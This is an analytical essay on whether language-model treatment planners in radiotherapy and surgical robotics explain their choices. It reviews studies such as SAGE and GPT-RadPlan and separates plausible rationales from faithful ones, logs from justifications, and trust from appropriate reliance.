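# Do conversational language model planners in medical devices explain their plans?

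## What these planners do and what explaining a plan means

A language model is a neural network trained to predict and generate text. Several research groups now use such models to plan medical treatment, for instance to choose dose settings for radiotherapy or to propose a surgical robot's next step. A language model planner is any system in which a language model proposes or adjusts a sequence of actions or settings to reach a stated goal. Many of these planners are conversational, meaning that the clinician asks for a change in ordinary language and the planner returns new settings with text about why it chose them. Developers often say that this text, or the dialogue around it, makes the planner explainable.

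That claim is hard to judge without knowing which fact about the plan needs explaining. Radiotherapy is a good field for finding out, because every planning step leaves a numerical record.

Radiotherapy is already planned with specialised software called a treatment planning system, which computes how a radiotherapy machine will deliver dose. Its optimiser looks for good beam settings, and its dose calculator works out the dose those settings would give. *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent* (Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues, 2025) describes a treatment plan as a set of instructions, generated in that system, that directs the linear accelerator, the machine producing the beam. Software generally counts as a medical device, or as part of one, when its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating patients, though the legal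 tests differ between jurisdictions. A treatment planning system clearly fits that description. A language model that writes settings into one may also count as a medical device once somebody offers it for use on patients. Much of the published work is at an earlier stage and replans treatments that patients have already received.

### The planning loop

The clinician starts by setting goals. The target is the tumour, usually with a safety margin around it, and target coverage is the percentage of its volume that receives at least the prescribed dose. Organs at risk are healthy structures that radiation could damage, such as the brainstem or the optic nerves. Most have an upper dose limit, and some limits are firmer than others. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 plan twenty head-and-neck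 cases. Maximum doses to the spinal cord, brainstem and jawbone were hard constraints, but the physician's figures for the salivary glands and throat were only guidance. Occasionally, the instruction for an organ was just to minimise its dose.

Stereotactic radiosurgery, which treats a brain tumour with a large dose in one session, adds the goal of limiting the volume of brain that receives 12 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) or more, to reduce the risk of radionecrosis, the death of brain tissue after irradiation. The review *Dose-Response Effect and Dose-Toxicity in Stereotactic Radiotherapy for Brain Metastases* calls radionecrosis the main complication of such treatment. In the patient series *Stereotactic radiosurgery for brain metastases*, the volumes receiving 10 and 12 Gy were the most important independent predictors of radionecrosis. A common cap on the 12 Gy volume is 10 cubic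 centimetres (cc).

That cap is a conventional cutoff for a risk that rises with volume. The same patient series cites an analysis of 198 tumours in which the risk of symptomatic radionecrosis was 55.3% above 10 cc and 22.5% below it. *Proposal of an Alternative Near-Minimum Isodose Surface DV-0.01 cc* uses much lower risks, 10% at 5 cc and 15% at 10 cc, and it includes the target in the volume, whereas Nusrat and colleagues exclude the tumour. A plan at 9.9 cc therefore passes, but passing does not prove that it is safe.

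Once the goals are in place, the optimiser needs to know how much each of them matters. It works with small cubes of tissue called voxels. The dose in every voxel depends on the intensities of the many narrow beamlets that make up the treatment, and the relation is linear: d = Ax, where x lists the beamlet intensities, d lists the voxel doses, and the matrix A holds the dose that each beamlet gives to each voxel. An objective such as "at least this much dose in the target" then becomes a penalty:

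(p / N) × Σ max(l − dᵢ, 0)²

Here l is the requested dose level, dᵢ the dose in voxel i, N the number of voxels and p the priority. An upper limit on an organ works the same way with the sign reversed. The optimiser searches for the intensities that minimise the sum of all penalties. *OpenGray* (Nusrat and Thind, 2026) gives this form for its own test environment, and Yang and colleagues describe the commercial system Eclipse in much the same terms, as a weighted sum of quadratic penalties.

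Raising p for the target increases the penalty for each underdosed target voxel, so the optimiser moves towards better target coverage, with larger penalties elsewhere. It can still return a plan that breaks a goal, because a penalty is not a limit. The penalty is a sum of squared shortfalls, which only loosely controls a goal such as "95% of the target".

This is why planning takes many rounds. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes routine practice as repeatedly adjusting objectives and priorities in response to dose feedback, which is laborious and depends on experience. The language model takes over this adjusting. It receives the current dose figures, usually with the results of some earlier attempts, and proposes new settings. In the planner of Yang and colleagues, these are the dose levels (l in the formula), while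 in SAGE, the radiosurgery planner that Nusrat and colleagues built at Henry Ford Health in Detroit, they are the priorities.

The treatment planning system then optimises again and recomputes the dose. The language model reads and writes numbers but never calculates the dose.

A human makes the final decision. In the study by Nusrat and colleagues, a medical physicist either accepted the plan or sent it back with a written request to make the dose follow the target's shape more closely. Other developers want more back-and-forth with the user. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a system that combines automatic planning with interactive refinement, and gives examples of requests a user may need to make, such as removing the part of the brainstem's outline that overlaps the target. Ding and colleagues call the evidence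 for language models in this role preliminary.

One patient's log from SAGE, which Nusrat and Thind set out attempt by attempt, shows the loop at work. The prescription was 21 Gy.

| Attempt | Priority of minimum target dose | Priority of maximum target dose | Coverage (goal: above 95%) | Highest target dose (limit: 26.5 Gy) | 12 Gy volume (limit: 10 cc) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 21.75% | 22.18 Gy | 3.25 cc |
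| 2 | 300 | 70 | 60.71% | 23.03 Gy | 3.43 cc |
| 3 | 300 | 50 | 87.97% | 23.61 Gy | 3.32 cc |
| 4 | 300 | 35 | 96.62% | 25.66 Gy | 3.79 cc |

In this run, the planner responded to poor coverage by loosening objectives that competed with it: the cap on hot spots inside the target and, over the same attempts, three "ring" objectives that hold down the dose around the target. It never changed the priority of the minimum target dose, though one might expect it to raise that priority to improve coverage. Coverage rose, and the highest dose rose to just under its limit. Nusrat and Thind add that they did not isolate the effect of any single change.

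### An invented iteration

The following iteration is invented and uses round numbers. A patient with one brain tumour is due for radiosurgery. The goals are coverage of at least 95% and a 12 Gy volume of at most 10 cc. After the third attempt, the treatment planning system returns coverage of 93% and a 12 Gy volume of 8 cc.

The model raises the target's priority from 100 to 140. It writes that coverage is two percentage points short and the 12 Gy volume is 2 cc below its limit, so a higher target priority should gain the missing coverage while keeping the dose to healthy brain acceptable. The planning system recomputes the dose and returns 95.5% coverage and a 12 Gy volume of 9 cc. The plan now meets both goals and goes to the physicist for approval.

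The model's text is a rationale, which means any text in which a model states reasons for its output, whether it comes before the output or after it. This one is sensible, and a physicist might well have written it. But it runs together claims that need quite different evidence, and someone reading it could want to know any of the following:

- Does the plan meet its goals?
- Why this plan and not another?
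- Why did the model make this change?

### Which evidence answers which question

Whether the plan meets its goals is a matter for the dose calculation. Before the change, 93% was below 95% and 8 cc was below 10 cc, so one goal failed and one passed. After it, both passed. The physicist can read this off the planning system with the model's text hidden, and the answer would be the same if a colleague, a script or a coin had picked the new priority. (It does assume that the dose calculation is right and that the goals were the right ones for this patient. Neither assumption has anything to do with the language model's account of itself.)

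Language models seem able to report this part accurately. Nusrat and Thind checked all 88 replies in the SAGE logs, from 39 runs, and in every one the goals the model listed as failing were exactly those that failed in the figures it had just received. This result is good but limited, because the model had been given the figures and the check doesn't show what it then did with them.

"Why this plan and not another?" is a contrastive question, so the current plan's dose figures alone cannot answer it. Suppose the physicist asks why the model did not loosen the cap on hot spots, as SAGE did in the real run above. To find out, the planning system has to rerun the optimisation with the looser cap. If it gets 95.5% coverage with a 12 Gy volume of 8.3 cc, the alternative was better for healthy brain and the model's choice needs defending. If coverage stays at 93%, the choice looks good. The rationale's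 claim that a higher priority would gain the missing coverage also compares two optimiser settings, and one more run would test it.

In *OpenGray*, Nusrat and Thind tightened a limit on the spinal cord for 25 head-and-neck patients, after storing a plan for each that met every hard goal, including the new limit. Four planning systems, ranging from a plain script to a full language model agent, then planned these cases. They always submitted a plan, but 24% of the plans missed a hard goal that the stored plan had met. The submissions listed the goals they had missed. If one of them had also stated that no better plan was available, the stored plan would have disproved it.

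Sometimes no better plan is available, and arithmetic can show this. In another set of tasks, part of the jawbone lies inside the target. For one patient, the two structures share 631 voxels. The target's goal allows at most 286 target voxels to fall below its dose level, so at least 345 of the shared voxels must reach that level. The jawbone's goal allows only 3 voxels above a lower level, so no plan can meet both goals. The general condition for such a conflict is O > m + n, where O is the number of shared voxels, m the number of target voxels that may be underdosed and n the number of jawbone voxels that may be overdosed.

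An unsuccessful search proves much less. Nusrat and Thind left two patients out of the tasks because they could not find a plan for either that met all the goals within three optimisation runs. They did not declare the goals impossible. A planner that writes, after three attempts, that the goals cannot be met has usually shown only that it did not find a plan that meets them.

A middle course is to compute a bound on what any plan could achieve. *Radiotoxicity in robotic radiosurgery* models the lowest achievable 12 Gy volume for a given tumour volume and prescription, under ideal assumptions such as a spherical target and evenly spread beams. If that minimum were 8.8 cc for the invented patient, a plan at 9 cc would have little room for improvement. All of this evidence comes from geometry and the optimiser, not from the language model, though the model may phrase the answer.

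Neither the dose figures nor any number of alternative plans can show why the model made the change, because several different processes could have produced the same new priority and the same text. The model may have responded to the 2 cc of spare volume. It may raise the target's priority whenever coverage fails, and would have done so even with the 12 Gy volume at 9.9 cc. Or it may have continued a pattern it could see in the earlier attempts. The plan is equally good in each case, but the process matters for later patients, because a model that ignores the 12 Gy volume will eventually push it over the limit while writing that there is room.

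An explanation from Yang and colleagues' planner mixes these kinds of claims. The goal for the jawbone was a maximum dose below 70 Gy. The model had tightened its constraint as far as 58 Gy, but the dose stuck at around 70 Gy while the penalty climbed. The model then wrote that "further sparing is difficult and may compromise PTV coverage" (the PTV, or planning target volume, is the target with its margin) and relaxed the constraint. Anyone can check in the record of the run that the dose had stuck. The claim that further sparing was difficult is about plans the model had mostly not tried, and the claim that these observations led to the relaxed constraint is about the model itself.

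Yang and colleagues describe this reasoning as interpretable, but they did not test that last link. They did compare runs with and without background information about the optimiser in the prompt. Protection of the organs was clearly worse without it, so the contents of the prompt affected the settings. The comparison does not show whether any particular sentence of the rationale reported that effect correctly.

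### Logs, justifications and causes

A planner's screen tends to show a log of actions, a justification and a causal explanation in one column of text, so it helps to name them separately. A log of actions records what happened and in what order. For example, it might record that at attempt 4 the target's priority went from 100 to 140, that the settings reached the planning system, and what the new dose was. A justification gives reasons why the change was good. A causal explanation identifies what produced the change.

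Logs are useful even when they contain no explanation of the plan. In one SAGE run, the model abbreviated its list of seven objectives with an ellipsis, and only the first objective reached Eclipse. No new dose followed, and the system reported the old values again for two attempts. Nusrat and Thind found this by comparing what the model proposed with what the software received. They would have missed it if they had reviewed only the final goal values.

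A justification can be sound even if it doesn't describe what caused the decision. If there really were 2 cc to spare, raising the target's priority was reasonable, even if the model did so only because it usually does. Similarly, a surgeon may choose an approach because she trained in it, then defend it on excellent clinical grounds. Those grounds still support the operation, but they are a poor guide to which approach she will choose next time.

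Rationales are easy to misclassify because they are worded as causal explanations ("I raised the priority because...") but readers judge them as justifications, by asking whether the reasons are good. The medical literature sometimes confuses the two. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, define explainability as the ability to understand an AI system's decisions and not merely to interpret them, a definition that could cover every question in the list above. They warn that step-by-step rationales are often not factually grounded. Yet their example of a faithfulness test checks whether the reasons a model gives for recommending a blood-pressure drug agree with clinical guidelines. Agreement shows that the reasons are good, but not that they led the model to choose the drug, which it might have picked because it was first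 in a list of options.

### Plausible and faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to separate the different things they want from an explanation, and later work adopted their distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. A rationale is plausible when a reader finds it convincing, and faithful when it correctly reports what caused the model's output. Plausibility depends partly on the reader, so a rationale may convince a trainee but not a senior physicist. No reader can tell from the text alone whether a rationale is faithful, because that depends on the model.

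Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, describe a plausible reason that failed a test of faithfulness. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, an examination question about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. The model chose an answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited the facial features among its reasons, as a doctor might. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers deleted the jaw and palate from the question, but changed when they deleted the heart defect instead.

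This is an examination question with five options, so the result is little direct evidence about a planner that reads dose tables. It does show that a reason can sound right and make no difference to the output. Such tests can also miss the influence of redundant information. The facial features may have contributed to the answer even though the rest of the case was enough to reach it. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures only how sensitive the output is to the text of the question, and does not look inside the model.

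An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. Bolla and colleagues imagine a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. Suppose an examiner asks why he diagnosed delirium in a patient whose electrocardiogram suggested another cause, and he replies that he always says delirium when the patient is old and confused. His answer faithfully reports how he reached the diagnosis, but it is a terrible reason for it. Similarly, a planner's rationale might state that the model raised the target's priority because it had done so in the last three attempts. No physicist would find that convincing, but it would be more useful than a polished paragraph about spare volume that had no connection to the change, because it would alert the physicist that the planner was repeating its earlier choices.

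Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as all or nothing, because a strict standard may rule out every explanation. That seems right for planning. The invented rationale might be correct that failing coverage triggered the change but wrong that the spare 2 cc played any part. Calling the whole text faithful or unfaithful would leave out what the physicist most needs to know, which is that the model was not taking the brain into account.

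### Trust and reliance

Rationales matter for safety because they affect how people treat the planner's advice. Over-trust is an attitude of trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. Automation bias shows in behaviour, as a tendency to accept an automated system's advice without checking it adequately. Either can occur without the other. A physicist who distrusts the planner may still approve its plans unread at the end of a long shift. Another may trust it too much but still check every dose figure because the department requires it.

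Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which requires more than a correct opinion of the system overall. Suppose a physicist knows that a planner produces acceptable plans nine times out of ten. If she approves all ten plans, her general level of trust may be accurate, but she has still sent a bad plan to the machine. Rejecting all ten would catch the bad plan but throw away nine good ones. She needs information that differs between the good plans and the bad one, such as a failed goal on the dose report. A fluent rationale may not provide it, because a model can write one just as easily for the bad plan as for the good ones. If the rationales persuade her equally each time, they raise her trust without improving any of her decisions.

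## The view that visible reasoning makes the planner transparent

Developers who call their planners transparent often mean that people can inspect the reasoning, not that it will persuade them. A planner that writes down its reasoning leaves a record to examine, while older automated planners left very little. Nusrat and colleagues make this argument most fully in their account of SAGE, and developers of other radiotherapy planners and surgical robots make parts of it.

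### The case for a written trace

Before language models, many automated treatment planning systems used a neural network trained on one hospital's past plans for one type of tumour. For a new patient, such a network returns settings or a predicted dose without explaining why. Nusrat and colleagues call these systems black boxes and add that each tends to be used only at the hospital that trained it. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, has a similar problem. In *Automated radiotherapy treatment planning guided by GPT-4Vision*, Liu, Pastor-Serrano and colleagues (2024) object that people can hardly interpret such software's decisions, and that it is notoriously difficult to write a reward that balances everything a clinician cares about.

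Nusrat and colleagues cite surveys from 2020 and 2021 in which radiotherapy professionals named explainability as a key condition for accepting AI. These surveys are good evidence that clinicians want explanations, but they predate language model planners and can't show that a model's chain of thought (a rationale written step by step before the final answer) would meet that demand.

Nusrat and colleagues propose the trace as a decision log that planners can review, departments can keep with their quality assurance documents, and investigators can examine after an adverse outcome. If a patient developed radionecrosis a year after radiosurgery with a neural network planner, investigators would have the input anatomy and the resulting plan. With SAGE, they would also have up to ten rounds of settings, doses and stated reasons. One line might even describe the 12 Gy volume as close to its limit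 but acceptable.

A planner that works in ordinary language is also easier to redirect. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* gives an example of a request that a physician could make to a colleague in a few seconds but that would be awkward to express as a reward. The user wants less dose to the brainstem, the left lens and the left parotid (a salivary gland) without much loss of target coverage, and will accept slightly more dose to organs on the right side.

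All of this would hold even if the planner wrote its reasons after deciding, but Nusrat and colleagues expected the written steps to improve the model's spatial reasoning as well as document it. If that is right, the text is part of how the model arrives at its settings, and anyone reading it sees part of the decision. Much of the view depends on this, because if the model would have chosen the same settings without the text, the text is only commentary, however good it sounds.

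### The SAGE experiment

Nusrat and colleagues studied 41 patients whom Henry Ford Health had treated between 2022 and 2024 for a single brain metastasis, a tumour that has spread from a cancer elsewhere. Each patient had received 18 Gy in one session. Two versions of SAGE replanned every case with the original beam arrangement. One version used Llama 3.1-70B, a general-purpose model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The other used QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

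Both versions received the same information: the patient's anatomy, the prescription, the state of the optimiser, and the priorities they had already tried with the resulting doses. Each had up to ten rounds. Ordinary code, not the language model, ended the run as soon as a plan met every clinical goal, and otherwise selected the best of the ten attempts.

The reviewing physicist sent back any plan with inadequate conformity, meaning how closely the high-dose region follows the target's shape. The written request was the same for every patient and model.

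Both models produced good plans. Median target coverage was 96.8% for the reasoning model and 96.2% for Llama, compared with 96.5% for the plans the patients had received, and no plan from either model fell below 95%. The reasoning model's plans did not differ significantly from the human planners' in coverage, highest dose, conformity or how steeply the dose fell outside the target. They gave a significantly lower dose to the right cochlea, in the inner ear (p = 0.022 after correction for multiple comparisons). After the written request, both models produced plans with better conformity, and the reasoning model's plans ended up closer to the clinical ones.

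Nusrat and colleagues' conclusion that SAGE's plans are equivalent to those of experienced planners is a little strong, because finding no difference in 41 patients does not establish that there is none, and they acknowledge that they set no equivalence margin in advance. Their explanation of the cochlea result is also doubtful. They suggest that human planners, short of time, stop once an organ is under its limit, whereas the model kept reducing the dose. But SAGE itself stops once the goals are met, and the left cochlea showed no such benefit. They also mention the positions of the tumours, the inherited beam arrangements and chance as possible explanations.

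The main evidence for the claim of transparency is a comparison of the text the two models wrote. Nusrat and colleagues used the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking to define six kinds of deliberate reasoning. They then wrote a script that searched the planning dialogues for words and phrases typical of each kind.

| Kind of reasoning | Some of the phrases that counted | QwQ-32B | Llama 3.1-70B |
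|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the problem down | "first", "then", "next" | 537 | 0 |
| Checking a constraint before acting | "would exceed", "checking whether" | 457 | 0 |
| Correcting an earlier step | "instead", "previous attempt" | 735 | 0 |
| Calculating | "delta", "greater than" | 1,162 | 49 |
| Weighing trade-offs | "balance", "at the cost of" | 609 | 7 |
| Predicting the effect on dose | "will cause", "expected to" | 1,888 | 58 |

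The researchers checked a random 10% of the script's classifications by hand but do not report how often the script was right. They also counted 25 replies from the reasoning model and 122 from Llama that the software could not read because the format was broken. They conclude that the traces can serve as auditable logs and offer a path towards transparent planning.

### From word counts to transparency

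The counts show that QwQ-32B writes a lot of text that sounds deliberate, which is unsurprising because its makers trained it to do so. The figures are totals rather than rates per thousand words. Nusrat and colleagues describe the Llama version as adjusting parameters without explicit justification, so it may have written "then" less often because it wrote little besides new numbers.

A script that matches phrases cannot distinguish a real constraint check from a sentence that is only worded like one. One of the listed phrases is "to make sure V12Gy stays under", where V12Gy is the volume receiving at least 12 Gy. The script counts any sentence containing that phrase as a constraint check, even if the model misread the volume or went on to propose settings that would push the volume over the limit.

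The predictions about dose deserve a closer look than they got. The model made 1,888 of them, about 46 per patient, each about what the next plan would look like. The planning system then computed that plan, so anyone with the logs could score the predictions that were specific enough to be wrong. A high success rate would mean that a physicist can learn something reliable from the trace about the effect of each change, and a low one would be a warning against relying on it. Nusrat and colleagues report how often the model made predictions, but not how often they were correct. This looks like the easiest of the missing analyses to do.

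Even accurate predictions would not show whether the text shaped the plan. Testing that requires an ablation, which removes a stated reason, or the input it refers to, and checks whether the output changes. For example, someone could delete the lines about the 12 Gy volume from the trace and see whether the model still chose the same priorities. Nobody did this with SAGE. Nusrat and colleagues instead compared two models that differ in maker, size and training data as well as in how much they write. They say that the association between reasoning behaviours and dose results does not establish causation, and that they cannot fully separate explicit reasoning from the other differences. Running one model with and without its chain of thought would have isolated the effect of the reasoning better.

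The comparison even offers some grounds for doubt. Llama wrote no constraint checks that the script could find in any of the 41 cases, yet every one of its plans met the coverage goal. Evidently, a model inside this loop can reach acceptable coverage without writing such checks. QwQ-32B may still need them, and Llama's weaker conformity and broken replies may result from writing so little. But good plans are not evidence that the written checks produced them.

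Llama acted on the physicist's request for better conformity, just as the reasoning model did. So a clinician can redirect a planner in ordinary language whether or not it displays its reasoning. Developers tend to present this ability together with transparency, but a planner's success at following instructions is very weak evidence that it is transparent.

Visible reasoning also makes a planner transparent only if clinicians can understand it, and the SAGE study did not test whether they could. The physicist accepted plans or sent them back according to numerical criteria. No clinician had to read a trace and say why the model had made a change, predict its next move or find a planted mistake. Nusrat and colleagues propose reader studies in which oncologists and physicists would rate AI plans against human ones, but these would again test the plans, not whether readers understand the traces.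 Length could also be a problem, because the script flagged about 130 passages of reasoning per patient, which is a lot to read before each treatment.

A defender could reply that hospitals already accept untested explanations from staff. A dosimetrist, the specialist who prepares treatment plans, writes notes about her choices, and nobody runs experiments to check whether they give the true causes. I think this reply has some force against anyone who demands a perfect account of the model's workings. But a department learns over years how a colleague's notes relate to what she does, and can question her when a plan looks odd. It has no such history with a new model, and counting phrases doesn't provide one.

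### What other radiotherapy planners claim and show

Developers made this claim, with qualifications, before SAGE. Liu and colleagues built GPT-RadPlan in 2024 around GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images as well as text, and tested it on 17 prostate cancers and 13 head-and-neck cancers. One part of the system examines images of the dose, another examines a table of doses, and together they write feedback on what to improve. A planning part then turns the feedback into new weights for the optimiser. Liu and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning and write that GPT-RadPlan's actions "always have an explanation", but they list as a limitation that the decision-making "remains partially opaque", which could make it hard for clinicians to understand or trust the recommendations.

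Every change of weight comes with a text, but the text does not show how the model got from "reduce the dose to the rectum" to one weight rather than another. The feedback is a separate input to the planning part, so a researcher could at least easily test whether it affects the weights by rewriting it and leaving the dose figures unchanged. The weights might not change in response, because the planning part also receives the current dose and the record of earlier attempts.

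Liu and colleagues also see an advantage in letting users state their preferences for a particular patient in plain language, but they say they did not do this in their experiments.

Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that instructing their planner to write out its reasoning before each change improved both the transparency and the accuracy of its decisions. They did not test the claim about accuracy by comparing runs with and without the written reasoning. They did run the planner without background information about the optimiser, and the average maximum dose to the spinal cord and its margin rose from 44.5 to 48.9 Gy, but this does not show whether the written reasoning helped.

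Their example patient also shows that a reason can be sensible without being specific to the number it supports. The physician had asked only for the lowest possible dose to the throat, without setting a figure. The model started with a limit of 45 Gy, on the grounds that this was "well below the current dose, but not so low as to risk infeasibility". A reader can confirm the first half against the dose report. But the same reason would apply equally well to 42 or 47 Gy, so it cannot explain why the model chose 45.

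Yang and colleagues have a better argument for interpretability, which doesn't depend on the model's text. They restricted the planner to the information a human planner sees and the settings a human planner adjusts. Their log includes a plot for each organ, showing the dose limit the model requested at every step beside the dose the optimiser achieved. Even without the rationale, a dosimetrist could see the model making large changes first and smaller ones later, and backing off when an organ's dose stopped responding.

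The proton planner goes further than the others in tying its reasons to something outside the model. Reinforcement learning software first produces five plans for the patient. The user selects one and asks for changes. The language model Qwen3-14B looks up the selected plan's settings and doses, compares them with those of the other four plans, chooses one of the four as a reference and recommends changes based on it. The user must confirm the changes before the software carries them out. The "evidence" in the title consists of these earlier settings and doses.

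One test case shows why such reasons help. The user wanted less dose to the left optic nerve and three other organs, with no loss of coverage. Before any special training, Qwen3-14B wrote that the reference plan had brought the nerve down to 30.04 Gy by raising the weight of its objective to 2.0, and recommended doing the same. The reference plan's weight was actually 1.0, but its dose limit was much stricter, at 26.46 Gy compared with 54 Gy in the current plan. The model's full set of changes barely lowered the dose to the nerve, from 54.58 to 54.43 Gy, and reduced the share of one target receiving its full prescription from 94.15% to 85.18%.

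This rationale looked well supported because it named an earlier plan and quoted the dose correctly, but it was wrong about the one fact that the recommendation depended on. A reader who opened the reference plan would have found the error at once.

After training on 42 examples, the model retrieved the settings correctly. It proposed a slightly higher weight and a limit of 48.492 Gy, and showed the sum, 80% of 54 plus 20% of 26.46. The dose to the nerve fell to 49.06 Gy, and 93.55% of the target still received its full prescription. A reader can check both the source and the arithmetic, which is progress. The text also gives a reason for moving only part of the way towards the reference plan, which is that this plan covered the target poorly. It gives no reason for moving a fifth of the way rather than a third.

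The training did not test whether such reasons drive the recommendations. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate example answers that a GPT model had drafted and the researchers had corrected. In the second, another language model, GPT-5.6, scored the model's answers against the corrected ones. The scoring covered which structures the model adjusted, whether it found the right prescription doses, and the direction and size of its changes. A model could score better by finding better settings while its explanations kept the form learned from the examples. There is no evidence that this happened, but the scoring would not have prevented it. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* proposes direct supervision of the intermediate steps, especially the choice of reference plan, as future work.

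It also argues that researchers should judge a planning model by the doses its changes produce, because recommendations that read well may turn out too aggressive or ineffective. Its evaluation therefore consists of dose results for eight plans from five patients, using requests the researchers wrote themselves. The trained model mostly followed these requests well. When asked to spare the right parotid, for example, it lowered the average dose there from 28.8 to 21.08 Gy and left coverage intact. These are encouraging signs for steering a planner through dialogue, but the test was small and no clinician took part in the conversation.

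Another experiment raises a different doubt about reasons that cite dose figures. *RadOncGym* (Miao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment in which a language model adjusts 12 objective weights for head-and-neck plans. The 600 cases came from 60 patients, each with ten different predicted doses to aim for. In the standard version, the model could request three full optimisations per case, and it then received the results for each clinical criterion along with detailed dose curves. In a reduced version, the three optimisations came at fixed times, and the model received only the average amount by which the plan broke its criteria.

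OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well in the reduced version. Compared with leaving all the weights equal, it cut the average violation by 0.590 Gy in the reduced version and 0.613 Gy with full information. So a planner could write a convincing paragraph about the left parotid even if it would have performed nearly as well without seeing the parotid's dose. These are averages over many cases, and the detailed figures may still have influenced individual choices. But they suggest that finding a figure in both the input and the rationale is weak evidence that the planner needed it.

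Miao and colleagues score their planners on dose and running time. Every method could test weights against a quick estimate of plan quality. With the same limits on rounds and full optimisations, GPT-5.6 Sol cut the average violation by 0.613 Gy, compared with 0.236 Gy for the best search method without a language model. One search method cut it by 0.484 Gy when given four times as many rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 27 minutes per case, compared with 20 to 22 for the search methods with equal limits. Results like these are a reason to use a language model planner even if its explanations turn out to be worthless.

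### Surgical robots

The need for readable reasons is more pressing in surgery, because a robot acts on the patient within seconds. *From Decision to Action in Surgical Autonomy* (Zargarzadeh, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot that clears blood with a suction tool. GPT-4V receives an image with the pools of blood numbered and a prompt that mentions clots and active bleeding. It returns an order for clearing the pools, with a reason for each pool's place in the order. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, moves the tool.

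Their example has four pools of blood, one still bleeding and another containing a clot. Without further guidance, the model put the bleeding pool first and the clotted pool second, because a clot might complicate suction or need special handling. The researchers then added a guideline to deal with active bleeding first, then go by size, and leave the clot until last because blood there has stopped flowing. With this guideline, the model put the clotted pool last, with the explanation that it was not flowing and posed the least risk of spreading.

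The second explanation has some support, since the researchers had supplied the guideline, the order changed to match it, and the stated reasons repeated it. The first explanation is more worrying, because the model gave the same clot as a reason for going second and then for going last, and either would probably satisfy a reader who saw only one. Zargarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the model may reason inconsistently when several complications occur together, which is why they added the guideline.

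The reasons also cover only part of what the robot does. They explain the order of the pools, but the reinforcement learning program determines the path of the tool. Zargarzadeh and colleagues criticise such programs because people cannot interpret their behaviour, and give this as a motive for adding a language model. If the tool struck a blood vessel on its way to pool 3, the reason for choosing pool 3 would be of little use to the investigators.

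Other researchers have used language models to explain what is wrong with the human's side of the conversation. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, built a filter for spoken commands. "Adjust the position slightly and proceed" should set it off, and an instruction to point the endoscope 30 degrees downward should not. Five differently prompted evaluators each score the command from 0 (clear) to 10 (highly ambiguous). The system then measures how unusual the scores would be for a command of each class, ambiguous or clear, using examples that people have labelled:

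|μ − μ_c| + 0.5 × σ²

Here μ is the average of the five scores, μ_c is the average for labelled examples of that class, and σ² is the variance of the five scores. When the evaluators disagree more, the command therefore fits both classes less well. If a command fits neither class or both, the system labels it uncertain. The system can ask the surgeon to clarify commands it labels uncertain or ambiguous.

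On 40 commands, half of them ambiguous, the system was right 70% of the time with Llama 3.2 11B and 82.5% of the time with Gemma 3 12B. When it flags a command, a separate language model writes a sentence or two on how to fix it, such as a suggestion that the surgeon specify the location of the tissue to be cut. This message may not describe what produced the flag, but that hardly matters here because the surgeon knows whether she gave a location.

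The greater danger is a command that Davila and colleagues' system fails to flag. With either model, it missed two of the five commands whose ambiguity could endanger the patient. A surgeon who is used to the system's messages might take its silence as a sign that the robot has understood her. Clinicians could make the same mistake with any planner they steer by dialogue. Nusrat and colleagues avoided the issue by sending the same carefully worded request every time. This kept the experiment controlled, but we learn little from it about what happens when a busy physicist types something vague.

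### What an auditable log can establish

These objections don't apply to the record of which settings the planner tried and which doses resulted. Suppose the log lists a target priority of 140 and coverage of 95.5% for attempt 4. A physicist can enter the same objectives into the planning system, run it again and compare the dose, regardless of why the model chose 140.

The reasoning is harder to reproduce. SAGE's models pick each word, or part of a word, somewhat randomly from the two most probable candidates, so a second run on the same patient may produce a different argument and perhaps different settings. If an investigator repeats the run and gets a different rationale, that neither confirms the first one nor shows it was false.

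In the radionecrosis case, the investigators could use the log to check whether any attempt had met the coverage goal with a lower 12 Gy volume than the plan the patient received, and whether the 12 Gy volume rose after the physicist asked for a change. If the department recorded this, they could also see who approved the plan and what figures were available at the time. A line in which the model accepts a high volume would show what text a reviewer could have read, but not that the model had weighed the risk.

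The text is still useful in such an investigation because many of its sentences can be checked against the record. Such a check showed that Qwen3-14B had misreported the weight in the reference plan. An investigator can check a rationale more easily when it names its sources, so the proton planner's explanations, which quote settings and show sums, are more useful than general remarks about balancing coverage against organ doses.

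This works only if the log comes from the planning system and not from the model's own account, as the SAGE run in which only one of seven objectives reached Eclipse shows. The log should also keep failed and unreadable replies. Llama produced about three per patient, and a summary of the successful rounds would omit them.

Logs from many patients could provide some evidence about what causes the planner's choices. A department could divide the rounds in which coverage fell short into those with plenty of room under the 12 Gy limit and those with almost none. If the planner raised the target's priority equally often in both groups, the department would have good reason to discount the planner's remarks about spare volume.

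## The view that a written rationale is not an explanation until it is tested

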